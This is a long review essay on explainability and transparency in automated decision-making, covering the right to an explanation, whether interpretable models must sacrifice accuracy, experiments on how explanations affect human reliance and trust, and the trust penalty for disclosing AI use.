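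Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right in most cases, arguing that its most plausible versions are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure the goods at stake. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Their disagreement with Vredenburgh is partly about facts. The right Vredenburgh defends depends on explanations protecting people better than the alternatives do, so a sufficiently good alternative would defeat it. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, instead base the right on trust between companies and the people whose data they use. They argue that informed consent continues after a customer agrees to the terms.

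### Explicability as a principle of AI ethics

In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed five principles for AI. Four came from bioethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The fifth was explicability, which combines understanding how a system works with knowing who is responsible for it. Part of their reasoning was that people cannot sensibly decide whether to hand a decision to a machine unless they know how it would act in their place. Explicability is therefore listed beside the other principles but included because it serves them. This fits Floridi's earlier view with Turilli, even though explicability is called a principle.

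Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that such principles apply the requirement to the system, when it should apply to particular decisions that need justifying, whoever or whatever makes them. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and it would be odd to demand that all children be "explicable". A program that blocks a suspicious card payment until the customer confirms it can do its job without giving reasons, but a loan refusal needs them. Robbins would therefore keep opaque models out of loan decisions.

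The distinction is useful, but it is hard to tell in advance which decisions are harmless. Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. At worst, the software seems only to miss cases that the operator would have had to spot anyway, but Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have recognised. A blocked card can also be serious for a traveller who has no other way to pay for a room.

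Robbins also argues that an explanation lets a loan officer check a decision only if the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable. The bank could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. But Robbins underestimates what the bank may still have to learn. An officer can know that debt and missed payments are acceptable grounds, and that height and skin colour are not, without knowing how many points to deduct for a missed payment. It is also easier to recognise a bad reason on seeing it than to list every good one beforehand.

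Maya Krishnan (2020) makes a more sweeping challenge in *Against Interpretability*, disputing the widespread belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretability" lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that other methods can achieve many of the goals for which people demand interpretability.

Tests for discrimination support the second point. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker treats the formula as a trade secret. ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did, as Hayes recounts. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly marked 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. To find this, the journalists needed data on many people but not the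 formula. However, an individual defendant cannot learn from a difference between groups whether his own score was wrong.

### Is the power to contest a decision enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Joel Walmsley (2020) tentatively suggests contestability, the ability to challenge a system's output, as a substitute when nobody can explain a model's inner workings. A person can call a decision wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it. Walmsley does not offer contestability as a replacement for all transparency. Companies can still be honest about why they built a system, what it can do and whether a customer is talking to a machine.

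Contestability could take several forms. A human reviewer could have the power to overrule the system. Developers could ask future users during testing whether its decisions seem accurate and fair. A learning system could also treat each successful challenge as an error signal and adjust itself, much as a music service learns from the songs a listener rejects. Walmsley recognises that review takes time, that reviewers have biases of their own, and that feedback is harder to use when the parties want different things. Nearly every defendant, for example, has a reason to call his risk score too high.

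The substitute works best when people can recognise an error from the output alone. Google Translate used to turn the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". Any reader of both languages could see the problem, and Google changed the system to offer a feminine and a masculine translation. The refused borrower is in a worse position, because she can appeal but, without reasons, doesn't know which fact to dispute.

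The reviewer who corrects every mistake would remove the woman's need to contest the decision, which is more than any real appeals process could do. She still wouldn't know how to qualify next year or have an informed view on whether the bank's rules were fair. Contestability can therefore replace some functions of transparency but not others, even if all of transparency's value is instrumental. If the bank also owes her reasons as a matter of respect, she loses even more by not getting them.

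### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer cannot describe the brain activity behind a refusal, and people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own motives. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued in 2018 that calls for explainable AI may therefore set an unrealistically high standard. When people justify their actions, they cite beliefs, aims and reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should be given at the same level and need not describe the system's internal workings.

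One reply is to hold people and machines to the same standard and demand more explanation from people. Vredenburgh's argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, and one of its main examples is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man is arrested and executed without learning the charge. British employment law already requires employers to give reasons for a dismissal on request in some circumstances. *Explanation and agency* similarly defends a right to explanation while denying that automated decisions are morally special.

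There are also reasons to treat loan officers and models differently. One officer's prejudice affects that officer's customers, whereas a lender may apply the same faulty model to every applicant in the country. An officer who cites high debt as the reason for a refusal also makes a commitment, because a manager can ask why if the next applicant has the same debt and gets the loan. A post hoc explanation doesn't constrain the model in this way, so the model may treat the next case differently. Vredenburgh adds that explanations of algorithms can be easy to produce, so the requirements should be at least as strict as those for people. That argument is weaker for very complex models, whose simple explanations may be misleading. The double-standard charge is a good objection to demanding that every internal calculation be traced, but it doesn't excuse an institution from justifying what it did.

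### Does disclosure lead to accountability?

If transparency is mainly a means, its value depends on whether it achieves its ends. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as an ideal, several of which concern what happens after disclosure. Information may reach people who have no power to act on it, or there may be so much of it that it hides what matters. Disclosure may also expose vulnerable people to harm. It can leave oversight to individuals, such as bank customers who lack the time or skill to audit a credit model. People may see a system without understanding it, and a description of a learning system can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking beyond the code to the people and institutions around it, since responsibility often lies there.

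Disclosure is insufficient given these limits, but it can still help. The Australian government used a program to detect overpaid welfare benefits by averaging each person's yearly income across the whole year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they were out of work and entitled to benefits. The program sent out many mistaken debt notices. Vredenburgh reports that once public campaigns had explained the general method, people could correct errors without a detailed account of their own case. This example is favourable to disclosure because the flaw was simple and claimants knew when they had worked.

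In a 2021 article, Monika Zalnieriute used the term "transparency-washing" for corporate openness that draws attention away from larger questions of power and obligation. She examined transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook, and argued that a focus on procedure leaves these companies' position largely unchanged. Three examples are too few to establish how common the practice is, and a self-serving disclosure may still help a researcher or regulator. But the criticism does give a reason to ask what a company offers besides disclosure. A bank, for example, might publish a detailed guide to its credit model while opposing any independent appeal against its refusals.

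In such a case the woman would know why she did not get the loan, but the bank could still ignore her reply. Vredenburgh accepts this limit and treats the right to an explanation as one of several rights that belong together. People can use an explanation to get a decision overturned only if there is an appeals process, and that process is of little use to them if they cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

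## Must a system become less accurate to be explainable?

Many engineers assume that a bank will make worse lending decisions with a scorecard anyone can check than with hundreds of decision trees. If they are right, a bank that uses the scorecard to give clear reasons will make more bad loans and wrongly refuse more applicants. Simple mathematics supports part of this belief, but less of it than people tend to think.

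### What the restriction can cost

Training a model means searching a set of candidate models, F, for the one with the smallest error on past cases. A bank that insists on an interpretable model limits the search to a smaller set, G, whose members a person can follow. If L stands for the error on the training data, then

min L(g) over all g in G ≥ min L(f) over all f in F,

because every model in G also belongs to F. The best interpretable model can never beat the best model of any kind on the training data. It may equal it, though, because one of the best models may itself lie in G. The inequality also doesn't carry over to new applicants, on whom a complex model can do worse if it has learned accidents of the old records.

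Suppose two lenders each review 400 past borrowers, 100 in each of four groups. Each lender compares a flexible model, which can make any prediction for each group, with a scorecard that adds up points for separate facts.

| First lender's borrowers | Repaid, of 100 | Second lender's borrowers | Repaid, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low debt | 95 | Steady wage, monthly instalments | 90 |
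| Missed payment, low debt | 70 | Steady wage, one payment after harvest | 20 |
| No missed payment, high debt | 60 | Seasonal work, monthly instalments | 20 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 20 | Seasonal work, one payment after harvest | 90 |

For the first lender, the flexible model predicts that everyone repays except the last group. Its predictions are correct for 95 + 70 + 60 + 80 = 305 borrowers, or 76%. A scorecard that deducts a point for a missed payment and a point for high debt, and refuses anyone who loses both, makes the same predictions, so the restriction does not reduce accuracy in this case.

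For the second lender, the flexible model is right about 90 + 80 + 80 + 90 = 340 borrowers, or 85%. No scorecard built on these two facts can match it. The two good groups' combined points always equal the two bad groups' combined points, so no threshold can have both good groups above it and both bad groups below. The best scorecard misclassifies one bad group and is right about 280 borrowers, or 70%. But if the lender adds one more fact, whether payments fall due when the borrower has income, a scorecard also reaches 85%. The lender's choice of facts and model form caused the loss of accuracy, and a different interpretable model removed it.

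The performance gap between readable and opaque models also varies widely on real data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression, which is a weighted sum much like a scorecard, scored 0.701 against 0.716 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. On another, it scored 0.224 against 0.638. On a third, it scored 0.358 against 0.974, but a single decision tree, which a person can also read, scored 0.932.

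### The medical case for putting accuracy first

Where the restriction does reduce accuracy, somebody has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine the loss is often unacceptable. People expect experts to explain their recommendations because they have in mind fields like structural engineering, where engineers can explain why an arch will hold. Medical knowledge has many more gaps. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood.

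Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory suggested that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that carefully testing whether something works matters more than explaining why it should. On this view, it is a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without assurance that patients gain something to offset the lost accuracy.

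A well-known pneumonia study seems to count against London's view. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the other models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that using it to decide who needs care would be a mistake. Regulators should therefore approve a system only for the exact task it was validated for, and developers should test it against current practice in prospective trials.

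This reply is sound, but it relies heavily on the trials. In a test on old records, using the asthma pattern would have improved the model's score, because the pattern was true of those records. A doctor reading a transparent model could object to the pattern before any patient was at risk. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a model can depend on local details that have nothing to do with the disease. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment. Such a model could fail when a hospital buys a new machine.

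*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that prioritising interpretability is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. That preference alone is a weak reason to accept more misdiagnoses, though a system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. Babic and Cohen (2023) also favour interpretable models where they are appropriate, but concede that choosing one will sometimes reduce accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather accept that loss openly than rely on explanations of black boxes, and they call such explanations "fool's gold".

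### Rudin's case that the loss is usually avoidable

London's argument applies only if the black box is more accurate. Rudin calls it a "myth" that there must be a trade-off, particularly for tables whose columns represent things people understand, such as age or debt. Rudin writes that complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones once analysts have prepared such data well.

The main example is COMPAS, the secret reoffending score that ProPublica examined, which draws on more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a rival model with three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives and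 negatives. The short model also leaves less room for clerical error. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of 130-item surveys will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

The COMPAS comparison is limited evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its maker published it. The comparison shows that a secret formula did not improve accuracy, but leaves open whether a complex learned model would. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence on that question. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

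Readable models can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, and the most accurate predictors it found were simple.

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect such results. A limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model, and many different models may come close to the top score. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, and argues that the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can follow. To find one, a program can look for the model with the smallest value of

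share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches are computationally hard, and many organisations lack staff who can run them. According to the Rashomon argument, a good interpretable model is likely to exist in many fields, but there is no guarantee of one in any particular case.

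To avoid choosing between accuracy and explainability, a designer might keep a black-box model and add a post hoc explanation. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) observe in *Implementing Responsible AI* that this leaves accuracy untouched, but the explanation may be unfaithful to the model. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A bank that did this would give some applicants false reasons for its decisions.

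### Do people understand the interpretable models?

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that simple models are the ones people understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested both how accurate models were and how well people understood them, using two public policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, when a school can tutor only a quarter of them. The other was to find houses near Seattle worth at least $645,000, when tax assessors can inspect only a quarter. For each problem they trained three kinds of black box, four kinds of interpretable model and a baseline that ignores the facts of the case.

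| | Pupils (1,044 records) | Houses (21,613 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best black box | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy, best interpretable model | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy, baseline | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Precision in the top quarter, best black box | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Precision in the top quarter, best interpretable model | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Overall accuracy barely differed. For an office with limited staff, a more important measure is precision in the top quarter, which is the share of correct picks among the 25% of cases a model ranks highest. For houses, the black box led on this measure by seven percentage points, or roughly 70 more correct picks per 1,000 inspections. The trade-off is therefore either almost absent or substantial, depending on the measure.

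To study how well people understand models, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, tried to predict its output for a given pupil or house, and then named the factor that mattered most to the model overall. Some black boxes came with SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each factor contributed to an output. The difference between the two classes of model was not statistically significant on either task. People predicted outputs best with a black box, and in the education group it was a black box without SHAP. They were worst at naming the main factor when they had a decision tree, often choosing the factor at the top of the diagram. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

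The finding is a useful warning that a model with a simple form may still confuse people, but it doesn't show that black boxes are transparent. Everyone, including those who saw a black box, received a summary of which factors mattered most. Bell and colleagues admit that the second task confused some participants, and nobody had anything at stake. The black box shown to participants was a random forest, which picked houses no more precisely than the decision tree (0.78 each), so they never saw the model behind the seven-point lead. Someone who can predict a model's output may still be unable to find a flaw in its reasoning, and whether explanations lead people to better decisions is a separate question.

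### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Interpretable models have improved since Rudin wrote. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues evaluated a new generation of generalized additive models, which fit a separate curve for each fact and add up the results. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues call that work strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), adding terms for pairs of facts makes these models substantially more accurate and keeps them interpretable. A term for type of work and payment schedule would have solved the second lender's problem.

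Black boxes have improved even more. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, such a network uses the rows with known outcomes as examples and predicts the rest without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets. A tuned explainable boosting machine, one of the best-known additive models, won 41% of its comparisons with other methods. Tuned XGBoost won 54%, and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, won 95%. On prepared tables, the most accurate method is now usually a black box.

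However, a win rate doesn't measure the size of the gap, since a method that is always slightly better wins every time. Researchers who build interpretable versions of foundation models report small losses in accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a mean of 82.87% on 55 datasets for a version that shows how much weight each past example received, compared with 83.05% for the original. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit one weighted sum to the whole table and correct it for each new case using similar past cases. Their method scored 1.1 percentage points lower than the foundation model TabICLv2 over 386 evaluations.

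Both results need qualifying. Eisenberg and colleagues' method uses the foundation model to choose the similar cases and does not explain that choice. A refused borrower could check the final sum but could not see why the bank had compared her with those particular customers. TabICLv2 is also no longer the leading model. On the October leaderboard, it is almost 400 Elo rating points below Kumo-Tabular. By the conversion in *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a 400-point gap means the higher-rated method should win about 91% of the time.

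For data other than tables, how much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the task. For images, Rudin reports networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from training images, about as accurately as the black boxes they were based on. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, nobody can run a comparable test, because no interpretable model comes close to their ability to write and answer open questions. Requiring a model that a person can follow would therefore mean giving up most of that ability. London's remedy is also harder to apply here, because it requires validation for a specific task and people use one chatbot for thousands. A chatbot can explain its own answer, but that explanation is post hoc and may be unfaithful.

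Designers can still limit what they use a language model for. A bank could use one to extract an applicant's income and debts from her documents and leave the decision to a scorecard. The applicant could then check the extracted figures against her documents and calculate her score by hand.

### What to measure before claiming a trade-off

The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is real for open-ended language tasks, and for tabular data on which a foundation model has outperformed well-built interpretable models. It is only an assumption when a vendor of credit or reoffending scores has never built a good interpretable model for comparison. Grote and Buchholz say that many supposed trade-offs in machine learning prove on close examination to be "false dogmas". *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with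 simple models, moving to additive ones and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

A designer has to try several interpretable methods, rather than judge by one weak scorecard, to test fairly whether they can match a black box's accuracy. This is because no method is reliably best. Billa and colleagues compared 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the task of sorting cases into classes such as "repays" and "defaults". The designer also has to tune each method as much as the black box and add new facts where the old ones are inadequate, as for the second lender. This takes time, and in the same comparison the methods that aim for the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

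A comparison of a simpler model with a more complex one should use cases that neither has seen, preferably from a later year or another site. The measure should fit the decision. If staff can follow up only a quarter of cases, for example, the designer can compare precision in the quarter that each model ranks highest. The designer also needs to know whether the gap in performance is larger than chance would produce, and whether the intended readers can follow the simpler model.

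If an accuracy gap remains, its importance depends on the use. A loss of 1.1 percentage points in accuracy means 110 more errors in 10,000 cases. A lender might accept that so that applicants can find mistakes in their files, some of which would otherwise lead to wrongful refusals. If the extra errors were missed tumours, a hospital screening for cancer might not accept them. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least show the public how much accuracy the black box adds.

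## Does telling people more help them use a system well?

A bank that chooses a slightly less accurate model because people can understand it expects that understanding to be useful. For example, its loan officers should get better at noticing when the model is wrong. Experiments on whether this happens have given mixed results, partly because studies often combine three different outcomes. An explanation can make people like or trust a system more, help them understand it, or improve the decisions they make with it. A loan officer may trust the model without knowing what its score depends on, or understand the scoring and still approve the wrong loans.

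### How information can help or hurt

Information helps mainly by improving a person's mental model, their working idea of what the system does and why. An officer who knows that the scorecard ignores savings can watch for applicants with large savings. A good mental model also lets people match their trust to the system's reliability. Theodorou and colleagues write that patients who distrust a care robot may refuse it and miss their medicine, while patients who trust it too much may keep using it after it has broken down. They also cite a 2003 study in which feedback about a system's failures helped people learn when to rely on it.

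Information can also do harm. People with information overload have more than they can take in and miss what matters. Even a modest display can distract an officer into studying the model's calculations instead of the applicant's file. A fluent explanation can give people unwarranted confidence in a wrong answer. True information can also discourage people from using a system that deserves their trust.

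### Trust after a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on the amount of information, which concerns trust. In an online course, 103 learners graded their own essays, then received a peer grade that software had adjusted for harsh and lenient graders. One group saw only the grade, another also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third got the explanation plus the raw grades from each peer. Everyone then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

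| What learners saw | Trust, grade about as expected | Trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and raw grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed learners and the others, but the gap returned in the group that also saw the raw grades. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency. This is a general rule based on little data, since each figure in the table comes from about 17 people on average. The third group also received information about outcomes as well as procedure, so the result may be due to the kind of information rather than the amount. Seeing the raw grades could have drawn learners' attention back to their disappointment.

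The trust score also mixes trust with self-reported understanding. One of its four questions asked learners how well they understood the calculation, but nobody tested whether they did. The experiment also didn't establish whether the grades deserved more trust. If a learner's grade was unfair, an explanation that restored her trust in it didn't help her.

### Watching a robot decide

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested understanding more directly in *Improving Robot Transparency*. They used a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. Its control program has six ranked goals, such as avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and sleeping to save its battery. Some observers saw only the robot, while others also saw a diagram in which each goal lit up as the robot acted on it. All the observers then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher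 who did not know which group each observer was in marked the answers from 0 to 6.

Among 45 people who watched a video, the average score was 1.86 without the diagram and 3.39 with it. Among 55 visitors to a science centre who watched the robot itself, the averages were 1.89 and 3.52. The observers had no training, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers later had a robot say its choice of behaviour aloud and found a comparable improvement. This suggests that speech, though slow, can work if it covers only the main decisions.

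People's sense that they understood the robot was a poor guide to whether they did. In the video experiment, 68% of people without the diagram and 74% of those with it said they understood the robot's objective, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although their actual scores differed a great deal. Many people who saw the diagram still badly misunderstood the robot. One observer with a technical or scientific degree wondered whether it was mapping the room to throw something into a bucket. The diagram also led more viewers of the video to say that the robot was "thinking" (65% against 36%), although the effect was not significant among the visitors. Nobody in either experiment had to make a decision, so the results don't show whether a better mental model leads to better use.

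### Spotting a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people's decisions in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts or eight. Some saw the model's formula, which in the two-fact version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so only the presentation could explain a difference in behaviour.

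People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, although they would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied it. In the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in the model, but this had no visible effect on what they did.

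The more troubling result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for this odd combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula that produced this error corrected it less than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before learning about the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among those who got no warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model. The warning essentially eliminated this difference. This is good evidence for distraction,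 though it comes from one model, one task and members of the public with little at stake.

Seeing the formula hindered people who were trying to price an apartment, but it was very useful to the researchers, who were looking for faults. They designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms. Finding that weakness in a black box would have taken much more work.

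However, professional training does not guarantee that someone will look for faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts income. Each used either a generalized additive model, whose curves a person can read, or a black box with SHAP, the post hoc method that Bell and colleagues also tested. The researchers had tampered with the data. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income. Only four participants noticed anything odd. One of the others saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

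On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise. Most of these were general weaknesses that the questions prompted them to consider, such as whether a model built on 1994 data would still work. They found an average of one of the four errors planted in the data, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important facts appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it, and few voiced suspicion. Those who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. Neither study had a group without tools, so they can't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding errors. They do show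 that experts can over-rely on an explanation, treating a chart meant to help them check the model as proof that the model is sound.

### Explanations from chatbots

These experiments used models that produced a number or robots that followed a plan. A chatbot writes fluent reasons for nearly everything, whether or not it is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from an AI system. Four of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave facts supporting the answer, not an account of how the model reached it. The table gives the share of people whose final answer was right.

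| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). But sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

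Whether an explanation improves decisions overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right with probability p. Adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources raises people's success by 6.5 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when it is wrong. The addition pays if

6.5 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 57%. Current systems easily exceed that on most factual questions, so on these figures the explanation would usually help. The calculation assumes that people respond in the same way to a more accurate system, and it hides where the cost falls. As errors become rarer, each one is still harder to catch than it would have been without the explanation.

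An explanation can help people catch an error if the explanation contains a visible clue. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 30.3% of people got the question right, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. This comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of AI help with tutoring decisions, similarly cites work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong.

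Many chatbots now also show the reasoning that precedes an answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that seeing this reasoning made people trust the AI more but draw less on knowledge that only they had. The model's raw reasoning was far too long to show participants, so the researchers had it condensed into a short first-person story, written as if the AI were working things out in the moment. The study therefore tested the effect of a polished narrative, which may be more persuasive than the original reasoning.

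*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly reports that, in controlled studies, explanations can increase reliance without improving the joint decisions of people and AI, and citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly. Making people think before they accept advice may curb over-reliance, but it takes effort. Newer experiments are better at measuring these outcomes separately. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asks participants how much they trust the AI and whether its reasoning helped them understand, and pays them 25 cents each time they correctly judge whether one of its answers is right. The payments depend on participants' performance, though their understanding is still only self-reported.

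### When honesty about using AI costs trust

Sometimes the only thing to disclose is that somebody used AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people that those who admit using AI are trusted less. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

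Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a departure from how the work should be done. The loss persisted when they changed the wording of the disclosure and when people already knew about the AI, whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary. It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

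An outside test with news articles gave a more mixed result. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 34 readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. The readers first read articles with no disclosure, then articles with either a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice described what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust in the articles averaged 10.3 out of 15 with no notice, 10.4 with the one-line notice and 9.9 with the detailed notice. The drop came entirely from lifestyle articles. Readers would have subscribed to the outlet after half of the sessions without notices, 44% of those with the one-line notice and 28% of those with the detailed notice.

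This failure to replicate is inconclusive. Only 16 people saw the one-line notice, so the study could easily have missed a modest penalty. Everyone also began without notices, so the order of the sessions may have affected the results. Prajod and colleagues also review several earlier experiments that found the label "AI-generated" made news seem less accurate or credible. The penalty looks real in many settings, but its size seems to depend on the work and on what the notice tells people.

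Losing trust by disclosing the use of AI gives people a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann write, in an article on a University of Arizona site, that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 30% by being found out. If the chance of discovery is q, a designer who stays silent loses 30% × q on average, which is less than 20% if q is below two thirds. The 30% is invented, but for any such pair of numbers, people who hide their use of AI do better under a voluntary scheme when discovery is unlikely enough. A compulsory rule would not remove the penalty for disclosing, but if someone enforced it, honest designers would no longer lose clients to rivals who use the same tools in secret.

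Disclosure may still be right even when it lowers trust. If the designer keeps the client's trust by staying silent, that trust depends on a false belief about who did the work, and the client may have good reason to care. Lower trust is a problem only when it is lower than the work deserves. If a professor's AI grades essays as accurately as the professor does, students told only that "AI was used" may trust their grades too little. The remedy is to tell them more, such as how often the AI and the professor agree. This has some support from one of the news experiments that Prajod and colleagues review, where naming the sources behind an AI-written article reduced the penalty. In their own study, readers asked to see an article's source 0.31 times per article without a notice, 0.42 times with a one-line notice and 0.46 times with a detailed one. Many said they did so out of interest in the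 topic, but a reader who checks more is arguably using the article better, even if she trusts it less.

### Does detail on request remove the conflict?

Designers can try to avoid overload by showing a short account first and keeping the detail behind a link or button, so that they don't have to choose between a usable screen and a transparent one. Theodorou and colleagues recommend preset levels of detail that users can adjust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until someone asks for it, though they did not test this. In the news study, 15 of the 34 readers proposed some form of detail on request, including eight of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice.

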